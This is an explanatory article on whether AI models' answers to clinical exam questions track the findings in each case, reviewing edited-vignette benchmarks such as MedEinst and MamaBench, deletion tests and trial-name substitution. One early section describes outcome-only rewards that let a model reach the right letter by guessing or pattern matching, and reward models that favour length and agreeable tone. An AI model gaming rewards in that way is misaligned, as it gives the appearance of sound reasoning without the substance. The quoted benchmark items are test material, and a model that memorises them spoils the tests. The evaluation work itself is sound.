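# Testing whether AI models' clinical answers depend on the findings in the case

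## What the tests ask and how the edits differ

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now score well above the passing mark on written medical exams. Much of the evidence comes from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled its 12,723 English questions from real and mock exams. The best system they tried answered 36.7% of the US test questions correctly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on the same 1,273 test questions. The top two scored 94.7%, compared with 60% for a passing candidate and 87% for a human expert.

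A typical MedQA item is a *vignette*, a short written patient case followed by a question. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days, some time after unprotected sex on a trip abroad. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for an enzyme that those cells release, and a culture grows nothing. The answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The case also mentions his diabetes and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis. The arthritis may be there to make lupus, one of the wrong options, more tempting. Part of the skill is recognizing which facts bear on the answer. A *decisive finding* is a fact in a vignette that makes one answer right and its closest alternative wrong.

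Researchers want to know whether a model's answer depends on the findings in the case. An answer *tracks its grounds* if it changes when the facts that justify it change and stays the same when they do not. The worry is that the model is *pattern matching*, which here means choosing an answer because its wording or the type of case is familiar, without using the facts that justify it. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, because it excludes a physician who recognises a disease at a glance from the patient's symptoms and so is still using the findings.

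### Why a high score leaves the question open

An exam score measures only how often a model picks the correct letter. Nananukul and Kejriwal list three ways a model can do so: reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training data. When they hid the options and had another model grade free-text answers, mean accuracy over twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on three sets of exam questions. Producing an answer is harder than picking one, for people too, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, but it suggests that 94.7% overstates what a model could work out from the case alone.

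Training does little to separate the three routes. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on questions with known answers. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an unusually pure form of this method to train a medical model, AlphaMed, on public multiple-choice questions, including MedQA's training questions. A response earned 1 if it ended with the correct letter in the required format, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the model had worked carefully through the patient's findings or guessed from the look of the options. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which covers Google's open medical models, also lists 9,275 MedQA training questions for reinforcement learning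 and for distillation, which means training on a larger model's responses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that checking only the final action can reward a model that reaches the right drug by a procedure that would fail if the case changed, for instance without looking at kidney function or allergies first.

Training on preferred answers has the same gap. In this training, people compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, note that reward models often rely on length and an agreeable tone. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that a feature can predict the preferred answer without tracking how good the answer is.

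Still, rewarding answers does not necessarily teach models to ignore the case. Sound reasoning presumably reaches the right letter more often than unsound reasoning does, so a reward for the letter should favour sound reasoning indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defends that view. Liu and colleagues also found that AlphaMed began to write step-by-step analyses, although the reward did not require them.

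A model's written steps are weak evidence of how it reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how likely its final answer already was. On 19 of 40 tasks, the written reasoning had less influence on the answer after reinforcement learning than before it. The study used a small model and non-medical puzzles, and an answer that doesn't depend on the written reasoning may still depend on the facts in the question, which is what matters here. It seems safe to say that rewarding the answer allows a model to rely on pattern matching wherever that gets the answer right.

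Models may also answer from memory. Every MedQA question was already free to read online when Jin and colleagues collected it, so a model's training text may contain the test questions and their answers. Outsiders can rarely check, because most developers don't publish that text. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorization indirectly by showing each model only a question's answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about one in four. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest. Familiarity seems to help a little but not to explain most of the score, though this comparison could overstate or understate the effect. An easy question may be easier both to answer and to guess from its options, and a failed reconstruction does not prove that the model never saw the question.

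The verbatim recall test in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) has the same limit. OpenAI's models reproduced little of the hidden question text, but this does not prove that the questions were absent from their training data. Even if they were absent, a model could still answer by pattern matching, because a new question may resemble thousands of others in its training data.

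### Two kinds of prediction

Editing the question avoids part of the difficulty, because the model has probably not seen the edited case and the tester knows beforehand whether and how the answer should change. The method comes from natural language processing. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people revise film reviews and sentence pairs just enough to make a different label correct. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built similar minimally edited sets for ten existing benchmarks in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) distinguished edits that should leave a model's output unchanged from edits that should change it in a stated direction.

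An *answer-changing edit* changes which answer is correct. The tester names the new answer in advance and predicts that the model will switch to it. *MamaBench* (2026), a set of maternal and child health cases, formally defines the clinical version. A base case *x*₁ has the correct diagnosis *y*₁. The edited case *x*₂ keeps the shared context and differs from *x*₁ as little as possible, but has a different correct diagnosis, *y*₂. A model *f* whose answer depends on the findings that justify it should give *f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁ and *f*(*x*₂) = *y*₂.

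A *content-preserving edit* is one that leaves the correct answer unchanged, such as rewording or reordering. If *x*′ is the edited case, the prediction is *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*). As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, this kind of test needs no answer key. The tester only has to check whether the output stayed the same.

Either prediction is easy to satisfy alone. A model that always chose option B would pass every content-preserving test as long as the options stayed in the same order, and a model that answered at random would change its answer after most edits of any kind. This is why the target answer is named and why it is useful to run both kinds of edit on the same questions. Gardner and colleagues count a model as passing a set of edited items only if it gets every item right. They also warn that failing a set can show that a model draws the line between two answers in the wrong place,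 but passing it cannot confirm that the line is right, because nobody can write out every nearby case.

A failed test can also be ambiguous, because almost any edit changes some of a model's answers, whatever the edit was meant to test. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA vignettes and measured the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the model's answer differs before and after an edit. The flip rate was 14.9%. When they instead paraphrased one sentence per vignette without changing its meaning, it was 14.1%, so the first figure on its own is weak evidence of gender bias.

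### One question, four edits

A dosing question shows the differences well because anyone can check the answer by multiplication. For most vignettes, no formula gives the new diagnosis when a symptom changes, so someone with clinical knowledge has to confirm it. *Beyond Accuracy* by Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), not the one by Ribeiro and colleagues, includes this example from MedQA's test questions.

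A 35-year-old man comes to the emergency department short of breath after a ten-hour flight. His pulse is 124 a minute, his oxygen saturation on room air is 90%, and he weighs 50 kg. His doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and start intravenous heparin, a drug that slows clotting. The question gives heparin's volume of distribution (roughly, the volume of fluid through which the drug spreads) as 60 mL per kg of body weight, and the target peak concentration as 0.5 units per mL. It asks for the loading dose, the first dose that brings the blood up to that concentration:

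60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

The options are 3,000 units (A), 1,500 units (B), 6,000 units (C), "Cannot be calculated, as bioavailability is not known" (D) and 30 units (E). The wrong numbers come from leaving out the concentration (3,000), dividing by it (6,000) or leaving out the weight (30). Option D is wrong because a drug given into a vein reaches the bloodstream in full. The weight is the decisive finding. The flight, the pulse and the oxygen reading explain why the man needs heparin but don't affect the dose.

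Purkayastha and colleagues asked models to write their own edits that would change the answer, and the models succeeded in about a quarter of attempts. In one successful edit, MedGemma 27B changed the man's weight to 100 kg. The dose becomes 60 × 100 × 0.5 = 3,000 units, so the answer should change from B to A. A model that only matches patterns would still answer 1,500 units, the dose for the familiar question.

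It matters which wrong answer a model gives. A model that uses the new weight but omits the concentration gets 6,000, so a move to C may well be an arithmetic slip by a model that did use the finding. But a model that uses the old weight and makes the same slip gets 3,000, which matches the target answer by accident. The edit also has to change every mention of the weight. The original gives it as both 50 kg and 110 lb, so changing only the kilograms leaves the patient with two weights, one of which still supports 1,500 units.

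**Deleting the weight.** The remaining three edits are illustrations that use the same question, and Purkayastha and colleagues did not run them. Without the weight, the dose can't be worked out from the case, so a model that uses the findings should decline to name one. This is an answer-changing edit, and its target answer is "cannot be determined".

However, the printed options make the model's choice hard to interpret. Option D starts correctly but gives the wrong reason, and option E could be mistaken for the one result still available, 30 units *per kilogram*. Before interpreting the choice, a tester would do well to rewrite D as "Cannot be calculated from the information given" and replace E. A pattern-matching model still answers 1,500, but so might a model that detects the missing weight and substitutes an ordinary adult weight. Using 70 kg gives 2,100 units, and the nearest option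 is 1,500.

**Removing the correct option.** A *NOTA substitution* replaces the text of the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it on 68 MedQA questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and all six models they tested lost accuracy. In the heparin question, the substitution removes "1,500 units" from the options but leaves the case and the calculation unchanged. A model that uses the findings should still calculate 1,500, see that it isn't listed, and choose "None of the other answers". A model that relies on pattern matching would probably choose another plausible number, such as 3,000.

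A model can do the sum correctly and still avoid "none", perhaps because it is seldom the right answer in exam questions. If the new text takes the same position as the old answer, the correct letter is B before and after the edit, so a model that had memorised only the letter would pass without doing the sum.

**Reordering the readings.** This edit puts the oxygen saturation before the pulse without changing any values, so the answer should stay at 1,500 units. It is the least able of the four edits to expose a pattern matcher, because a model that responds to the general look of a heparin question will also stay at 1,500. Only a model that depends on the exact wording should change its answer. If the answer does change, the reason may be the general sensitivity that Yang and colleagues measured, or randomness, since many models give varying answers to an identical question. Asking the unedited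 question several times shows how much of the change is due to randomness.

| Edit | What changes | A model that uses the findings | A pattern matcher | Another cause of the same failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weight to 100 kg | The decisive finding; 3,000 units is now correct | Moves to 3,000 units | Stays at 1,500 units | The tester left "110 lb" in the case |
| Delete the weight | The case no longer determines a dose | Declines to name a dose | Still picks 1,500 units | The model assumes a typical adult weight and takes the nearest option |
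| Replace "1,500 units" with "None of the other answers" | The list of options; the case stays the same | Computes 1,500 units, then chooses "none" | Picks another number, such as 3,000 units | Reluctance to choose "none" after a correct calculation |
| Swap the order of the pulse and oxygen readings | Only the order of two facts | Stays at 1,500 units | Usually stays too; moves if it relies on exact wording | Sensitivity to any edit, or random variation between runs |

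## Changing the decisive finding so that a different answer is right

Anyone who edits a diagnostic case has to show that the new finding makes another disease the best answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *MedEinst* with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They named the benchmark after the Einstellung effect, people's tendency to stick with a familiar solution when a problem needs a different one.

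### Building the pairs

The cases come from DDXPlus, a public dataset of simulated patients. Each record contains the patient's symptoms and medical history, the true disease, and a list of possible diseases with a probability for each. Chen and colleagues kept only records in which the true disease and its top competitor differed in probability by less than 0.5%, so that a model could not get the answer right by favouring the likelier disease.

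A language model then turned each record into a first-person account and edited it in three steps. First, it picked the phrase most typical of the original disease but not of the competitor. Next, it chose a finding of similar weight from DDXPlus's list for the competitor. Finally, it rewrote the sentence containing the original phrase to convey the new finding, with instructions to change nothing else.

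In one pair, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low oxygen. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. In the original case he has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. The edited case keeps the family history but replaces the line about his own pneumothorax with one about a deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism.

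GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each edited case. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of them agreed that the evidence made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely". A decisive finding must also make the old diagnosis wrong, but the judges did not have to say whether it did. In the chest-pain case, a past clot makes an embolism much more likely, but a young smoker with sudden chest pain and a family history of pneumothorax could still have a pneumothorax, and a physician would want a chest scan before ruling it out. A model that still answers pneumothorax may have taken the new line into account but given it too little weight, or even a defensible weight.

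Four physicians, each with more than eight years' experience, reviewed a random sample of 1,500 pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, including whether the diagnoses were appropriate and the edit minimal. A pair had to satisfy all seven criteria to pass, and the reported pass rate was 96.1%. This is inconsistent with the lowest reported pass rate on a single criterion, 94.3%, because the share of pairs passing all seven cannot exceed the share passing any one. With either figure, outright mistakes in the answer key seem too rare to explain the error rates below. It is less clear how many of the approved edits establish the diagnosis and how many only make it more likely.

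### Scoring a pair

As before, *x*₁ is the original case with correct diagnosis *y*₁, and *x*₂ is the edited case with correct diagnosis *y*₂. Chen and colleagues report three scores for a model *f*:

- *Baseline accuracy* is the share of all pairs for which *f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁.
- *Robust accuracy* is the share of all pairs for which *f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁ and *f*(*x*₂) = *y*₂.
- The *bias trap rate* is the share for which *f*(*x*₂) = *y*₁, counting only the pairs for which *f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁.

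The trap rate has a different denominator from the other two scores, so the three are easier to compare as counts per 100 pairs. GPT-5 scored 54.30% on the original cases, 15.78% on robust accuracy and 51.87% on the trap rate. Out of 100 pairs, it diagnosed about 54 original cases correctly. After the edit, it kept the old diagnosis in 28 of those 54 pairs, moved to the new one in 16 and named a third disease in the remaining 10. Neither robust accuracy nor the trap rate shows these third-disease errors directly.

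| Model | Baseline accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Bias trap rate (%) | Keeps the old diagnosis, per 100 pairs | Names a third disease, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.30 | 15.78 | 51.87 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58 | 10.97 | 60.90 | 33 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.20 | 11.32 | 46.12 | 19 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09 | 12.36 | 42.98 | 18 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.25 | 11.86 | 43.46 | 17 | 11 |

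The last two columns follow from the published scores and count only pairs whose original case the model got right.

### Are stronger models blinder?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest baseline accuracy of the models tested, but both had trap rates above 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 12 points less accurate on the original cases and had a lower trap rate, 43%. Chen and colleagues interpret these results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They propose that a stronger model has better learned which symptoms usually go with which diseases, so it becomes overconfident in the diagnosis those associations suggest and misses a finding that contradicts it.

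Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower trap rate than GPT-5 because it named a third disease more often. Of the original cases that each model got right, GPT-5, Claude and the much smaller Qwen3-32B each moved to the new diagnosis in 29%. Claude named a third disease in 28% of those pairs, compared with 19% for GPT-5. DyLAN, a system in which several copies of Qwen3-32B work on a case together, had a lower trap rate than Qwen3-32B alone (41.69% against 43.46%) but also solved fewer pairs (8.11% against 11.86%).

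Gemini 2.5 Pro does look worse at using the new finding, since it moved to the new diagnosis in only 20% of the pairs. But Baichuan-M2-32B, a mid-sized medical model with a baseline accuracy of 45%, had the highest trap rate, 66.10%. Lingshu-7B, which got only 15% of the original cases right, had the lowest rate among the plain models, 36.74%. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness, which fits poorly with their slogan.

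Suppose a model narrows every case down to the two intended diagnoses and then picks one by coin toss, separately for the original and the edited case. On average, it would get 50% of the originals right, solve 25% of the pairs and have a trap rate of 50%. GPT-5's baseline accuracy and trap rate are close to those figures. Its robust accuracy is below 25%, partly because it sometimes names a third disease, which the coin-tossing model never does. With those answers excluded, GPT-5 keeps the old diagnosis in 28 of 44 pairs (64%), more often than the coin-tossing model would.

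The near-ties help explain the low baseline scores. If two diseases are equally likely on the evidence, even an ideal diagnostician would get only about half of the original cases right. But the near-ties don't explain the trap rate. An edit that removes a finding that supports one disease and adds one that supports the other should break the tie, and the ideal diagnostician would then switch almost every time.

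Even a model that uses the new finding can be expected to lean somewhat towards the old diagnosis, because the two versions of a case share almost all of their text. Counting only the pairs in which the model got the original right selects cases whose shared details already incline it towards the old diagnosis. One new sentence then has to outweigh those details. The trap rates were also high for pneumonia and pericarditis in almost every model. The models may share a bias towards these diseases, or the edits to those cases may be weak. The scores cannot show which explanation is right.

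All three judges were also among the models tested. This probably doesn't explain the high trap rates, because screening out cases that a model finds unconvincing should make the benchmark easier for that model. But the overlap does show that the screening was lenient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped approve these diagnoses as likely when the prompt named them, but often missed them when diagnosing the same cases.

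The pattern does not hold on *MamaBench* either. There, three clinicians wrote 217 pairs by hand, and the models with higher baseline accuracy mostly had lower trap rates:

| Model | Baseline accuracy (%) | Trap rate, any wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4 | 35.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 25.8 |

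The trap rate in *MamaBench* is broader because it counts any wrong answer on the edited case, including a third disease. By that definition, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B would all score 71% on MedEinst, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 80%. Comparing trap rates from the two benchmarks without converting them makes newer models appear to have improved far more than they have.

The broader measure can't distinguish a model stuck on the old diagnosis from one that finds the edited case hard. *MamaBench* gives counts for all four possible outcomes for one setup, GPT-4o with access to reference texts. GPT-4o got both cases right in 94 pairs, only the original in 61, only the edited case in 36 and neither in 26. Of the 155 pairs where it got the original right, it got the edited case wrong in 61, a trap rate of 39%. Across all 217 pairs, it got the edited case wrong in 87, or 40%. Getting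 the original right made almost no difference to its chances on the edited case, so the 39% looks like ordinary difficulty. However, a tendency to stick to the old diagnosis could be hidden by an opposite effect, since a pair that is easy in one version tends to be easy in the other. Anyone running such a test should publish all four counts and say how many of the wrong answers were the old diagnosis.

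### A remedy and its training cases

Chen and colleagues also built a system, ECR-Agent, to make Qwen3-32B weigh the evidence more carefully. The model first lists five candidate diagnoses and, separately, the patient's findings, marking each finding as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for features that distinguish the candidates. Each candidate gains points for findings that match it and loses points for findings that conflict with it and for expected findings that are missing. The model receives these results before it gives a final diagnosis.

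The full system also has a memory. Before the test, it worked through 853 training cases built in the same way as the test cases. When it got one wrong, GPT-5 gave it up to three rounds of feedback. The system stored the reasoning that led to correct answers and a summary of what it had learned about each disease. It may therefore have improved by learning how the benchmark's edits work.

| System | Baseline accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Bias trap rate (%) | Moves to the new diagnosis, % of originals right |
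|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.25 | 11.86 | 43.46 | 29 |
| With the reasoning steps | 55.49 | 19.94 | 38.32 | 36 |
| With the reasoning steps and memory | 69.49 | 24.21 | 33.75 | 35 |

The reasoning steps accounted for 5.1 points of the 9.7-point fall in the trap rate. Training on similar cases therefore can't explain the whole gain, if the version without memory had no access to the disease summaries built from those cases. The reasoning steps also raised the share of pairs in which the model reached the new diagnosis, from 29% to 36%.

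The memory lowered the trap rate by another 4.6 points, but only because the system named a third disease more often. The share of pairs in which the system moved to the new diagnosis did not rise. The memory helped most on the original cases, where accuracy rose by 14 points, which suggests that it mostly taught the system about DDXPlus's 49 diseases and their usual findings. A test on pairs from another source, such as *MamaBench*, would show how much of either gain carries over.

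The system's record for the chest-pain case is another reason for caution, because the system reaches the intended diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, partly by treating the past clot as ruling out a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). This is wrong, since a person who has had a clot can still have a pneumothorax. Yet a system that reasoned this way would score well on a benchmark in which the unusual detail in the history always determines the right answer.

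*MamaBench* also proposes a remedy that changes how the model retrieves reference passages. Because the two versions of a case are so similar, an ordinary search returns nearly the same passages for both. The method extracts each clinical detail and runs an extra search on any that the first passages don't cover. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it lowered the trap rate from 25.8% to 20.3%, or about ten fewer pairs. With GPT-4o, the full method lowered the rate from 39.4% to 35.9%, but the number of pairs that failed after a correct original only fell from 61 to 60. The rate improved because GPT-4o got 12 more originals right. The method also includes written instructions based on an analysis of 113 earlier failures. If those failures came from the same 217 pairs, part of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to the test.

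### Misleading cues without a matched pair

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same fixation with 100 new questions instead of edited cases. In each question, a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes an anticoagulant such as heparin, and one of the options is bleeding in the brain. That is a common complication in exam questions, but this patient was born without a brain. Other questions give a test result near the usual cut-off for treatment, but the cut-off doesn't apply to the patient described. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information.

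Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. In one error, when asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. All the models are at least about two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of how models in use in late 2026 would perform.

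The main weakness of the design is that the questions have no ordinary counterparts. When a model picks the brain bleed, the result doesn't show whether it would have answered correctly without the misleading cue. It might lack the knowledge, misread the question, or be reluctant to ask for more information in what looks like an exam. Kim and colleagues tried to rule out gaps in knowledge by keeping only questions that at least two of three physicians considered fair for a new medical graduate, but they acknowledge that this review doesn't establish that the errors come from the Einstellung effect. A second version of each question would help. In this example, the same patient would have a brain, the bleed would be the correct answer, and the two versions would form an answer-changing pair.

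A majority of the physicians missed 20 of the 100 questions, which raises doubts about the answer key. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would make a model change its answer between repeated runs. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. But a wrong answer key could produce consistent errors too, because a model that gave the same sensible answer every time would be marked wrong every time. The researchers also read the eight questions and found no systematic flaws, which is stronger evidence that the questions are sound.

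### Letting the model write the edit

Writing pairs by hand is slow, but the tested model can write them instead. Purkayastha and colleagues, who supplied the heparin example, gave six models 150 MedQA questions each. For each question, the target was the first option the model had not chosen. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, rewrite the question and answer it again. An attempt counted as valid if the model then chose the target and the change was plausible and small.

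Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. MedGemma 27B produced 95 of them in 150 attempts (63%), and the other five models produced 133 in 750 (18%). Most of the six were small or low-cost models, including GPT-4o mini and the 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM, so the result can't be extended to the strongest models. Some target answers were also much harder to reach than others. Changing a single number can make a different dose correct, but there may be no small change that makes an arbitrary disease the best diagnosis.

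Failures are also hard to interpret, because the same model edits the question and then answers it. In one MedQA question, a 24-year-old man has patchy bowel inflammation that suggests Crohn's disease, and the correct answer is a type of tissue change called a noncaseating granuloma. GPT-4o mini had to edit the case so that a different tissue finding was correct. It changed the man to a woman, then answered "granuloma" again. That answer was right, since the patient's sex has no bearing on the question, but the attempt counts as a failure because the edit didn't change the correct answer. In 385 of the 672 invalid attempts, the answer likewise stayed the same after the edit.

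Errors can also run the other way if a model writes an edit that doesn't justify the target and then chooses the target anyway. No clinician checked the edits. GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgments, and a realistic change to a patient doesn't necessarily make the target correct. The 25% is best read as a rough measure of how well these models can say what would have to be different for another answer to be right. A model could lack this useful skill and still respond correctly to an edit written by somebody else.

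Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a similar test on ten models. Each model rewrote a question so that the option just before the original answer became correct, without changing the options, and then answered the new question. The example in the prompt is a question about the capital of France, with London listed just before Paris. Changing "France" to "England" makes London correct. The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, which removes one source of confusion that Purkayastha and colleagues left in.

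The scores are adjusted for guessing. If *p* is the share of rewritten questions on which the model picks the intended option, and there are four options, the adjusted score is

(*p* − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. For the medical concepts in the study, the average was 0.61. Working backwards, the models picked the intended option about 71% of the time. This was also the least repeatable of the study's twelve tests: when the researchers reran a sample of its questions five times each, about 15% of the results differed from the most common result for that question.

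The other 29% could be bad rewrites, bad answers or good answers to bad rewrites. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether a sample of outputs followed the format instructions, but deliberately did not check whether the intended option had become correct. A pass is also ambiguous, because a model that misunderstands a disease can write a question based on that misunderstanding and then give the answer that fits it.

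The study's main finding makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Models with higher average consistency across the twelve tests also repeated more clinical mistakes from a set that physicians had confirmed. This relationship holds between models but disappears when comparing different medical concepts within the same model, and it weakens considerably when one test of incomplete explanations is left out, so it isn't evidence that rewriting questions well makes a model dangerous. But it does show that a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong, so a test in which the model writes its own answer key needs an outside check.

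### When a model should not follow the text

All of these tests assume that a good model treats the information in the case as true. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) examined where that assumption fails. The researchers took 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each with reports of the clinical trials needed to answer it. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They left the trial results unchanged. A model could answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different, or that the evidence was uncertain.

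The nine models mostly gave the same answers as before. Without the trial reports, they were more likely to answer "uncertain" about an absurd treatment, so they could partly detect that something was wrong. When given the reports, they largely accepted the text. One model calculated the difference in results between the "ladder" group and the control group without commenting on the treatment. Another suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat material, possibly one the body can absorb. A prompt encouraging scepticism helped only a little. For every model, it raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points compared with the real treatments.

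Whether this is a failure depends on what the question asks. The questions begin with words such as "Given these studies". Replacing the name is a content-preserving edit if the task is to report what the trials found, so the answer should stay the same. But if the task is to advise a patient, it is an answer-changing edit, and the right response to a trial of mustard gas is to reject its conclusion. A model that rejected every nonsense word would be too sceptical, because a new drug's name is also a word that the model has never seen, and a useful model must be able to read a trial of that drug. Mo and colleagues say that the boundary is unclear and don't propose a general rule, but they object that the models seem to have no boundary at all.

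Mo and colleagues scored each answer with a single label, which makes the problem look more like a forced choice than it is. A careful reader could say that the reported outcome was higher in the mustard gas group and add that the report cannot be genuine, but one label cannot record both statements. They also examined the models' written reasoning and found that, for toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no sign of doubt. This finding is better evidence of a safety problem than the labels alone.

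The results appear to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models seemed to rely more on their expectations than on the text. Differences between the edits may explain this. In the chest-pain case, only one line changes and several of the remaining details still fit the old diagnosis, whereas in the trial reports the new name appears everywhere and nothing in the text counts against it. In a case study of one small model, Mo and colleagues found that after about six mentions of "toaster" as a treatment, the model's internal representation of the word resembled that of a real treatment. Models may give whichever answer most of the text supports, which would produce too little change in the chest-pain case and too much in the trial reports. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by varying how many details in a case support the new diagnosis.

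An edit meant to change the right answer has to use a believable finding. The man's weight in the edited heparin question, 100 kg, is believable. If it were 500 kg, a model that questioned the number before calculating a dose would be doing what a good pharmacist does. The instructions should also specify whether to take the stated facts as true, and the scoring should allow a model to give the answer that follows from the text while pointing out that the text looks wrong.

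## Deleting the findings, or the whole case

Deleting a finding takes less work than replacing it, because the tester doesn't have to invent a believable new one. The inference also looks simpler. If a model gives the same answer without the facts that justify it, something else produced the answer. But the right response after a deletion depends on what the tester deleted.

If a test deletes the decisive finding, the right response may be another diagnosis, a request for the missing fact, or the original answer if the remaining findings are strong enough. If it deletes the whole vignette, the model should say that "What is the most likely diagnosis?" has no answer, but a question about a general fact, such as which drug reverses heparin, can still be answered. If it deletes an accompanying image, the right response depends on whether the text already describes what the image shows.

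### Deleting one finding

*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a missing fact matters. It uses 16 clinical scoring systems, which typically add up points for a patient's findings. Suppose patients with 4 or more points need treatment, and one item worth a single point is missing. A patient who already has 5 points needs treatment whatever the missing item shows, while a patient with 3 points needs it only if the missing item adds a point.

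Models could explain most of the scoring systems but became less accurate when information was missing. In 102 of 125 errors made while reasoning step by step, the model assumed a plausible value for the missing item and drew a firm conclusion from it. Assuming that the man on heparin weighs 70 kg would be the same mistake. Changing the prompt mostly made models decline to answer more or less often overall, without making them better at recognizing when they should.

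Ajmal, Roy and colleagues cut down longer cases in *CLExEval* (2026). Clinicians ranked the clues in 40 reports of rare diseases and wrote four versions of each, with progressively less information. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the full reports to 32.5% on the barest version. Ajmal and colleagues suggest that some of the model's success depends on explicit descriptions rather than robust reasoning. But a model that uses the findings should also lose accuracy when they are removed, as a physician would, so a steady score would be more suspicious than a drop.

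The full reports could also contain the name of the disease. The paper gives accuracy only for the first and last versions, but its breakdown of the errors is detailed enough to work out the others:

| Version of the case | GPT-4o mini, correct out of 40 | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 38 | 31 |
| Without the name of the disease | 26 | 24 |
| Also without the strongest clue | 25 | 19 |
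| Also without the second-strongest clue | 12 | 17 |
| With most major clues removed or made vague | 13 | 9 |

Almost half of GPT-4o mini's fall came from removing the name of the disease. When the strongest clue was also removed, the model missed only one more case, presumably because other clues pointed to the same diagnosis. It missed another 13 after the second clue was removed. So if a tester deletes one finding and the answer stays the same, the tester can't yet conclude that the model ignored that finding. Someone with clinical knowledge first has to confirm that the rest of the case no longer supports the answer.

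The response format matters too. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets a model name a diagnosis, ask for more information or pass the case to a clinician, and tells it never to assume a finding it hasn't seen. The model sees the list of available questions only after choosing to ask, so it can't use the list as a clue to what is missing.

### Deleting the image

Many medical questions come with a scan or a photograph. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on two sets of such questions, named after the journals NEJM and JAMA, with and without the images. They also ran most of the models on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text. *Nature Medicine* has since published the study. These are the preprint's figures, as percentages correct:

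| Model | JAMA, with → without image | NEJM, with → without image | 175 questions that need the image, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
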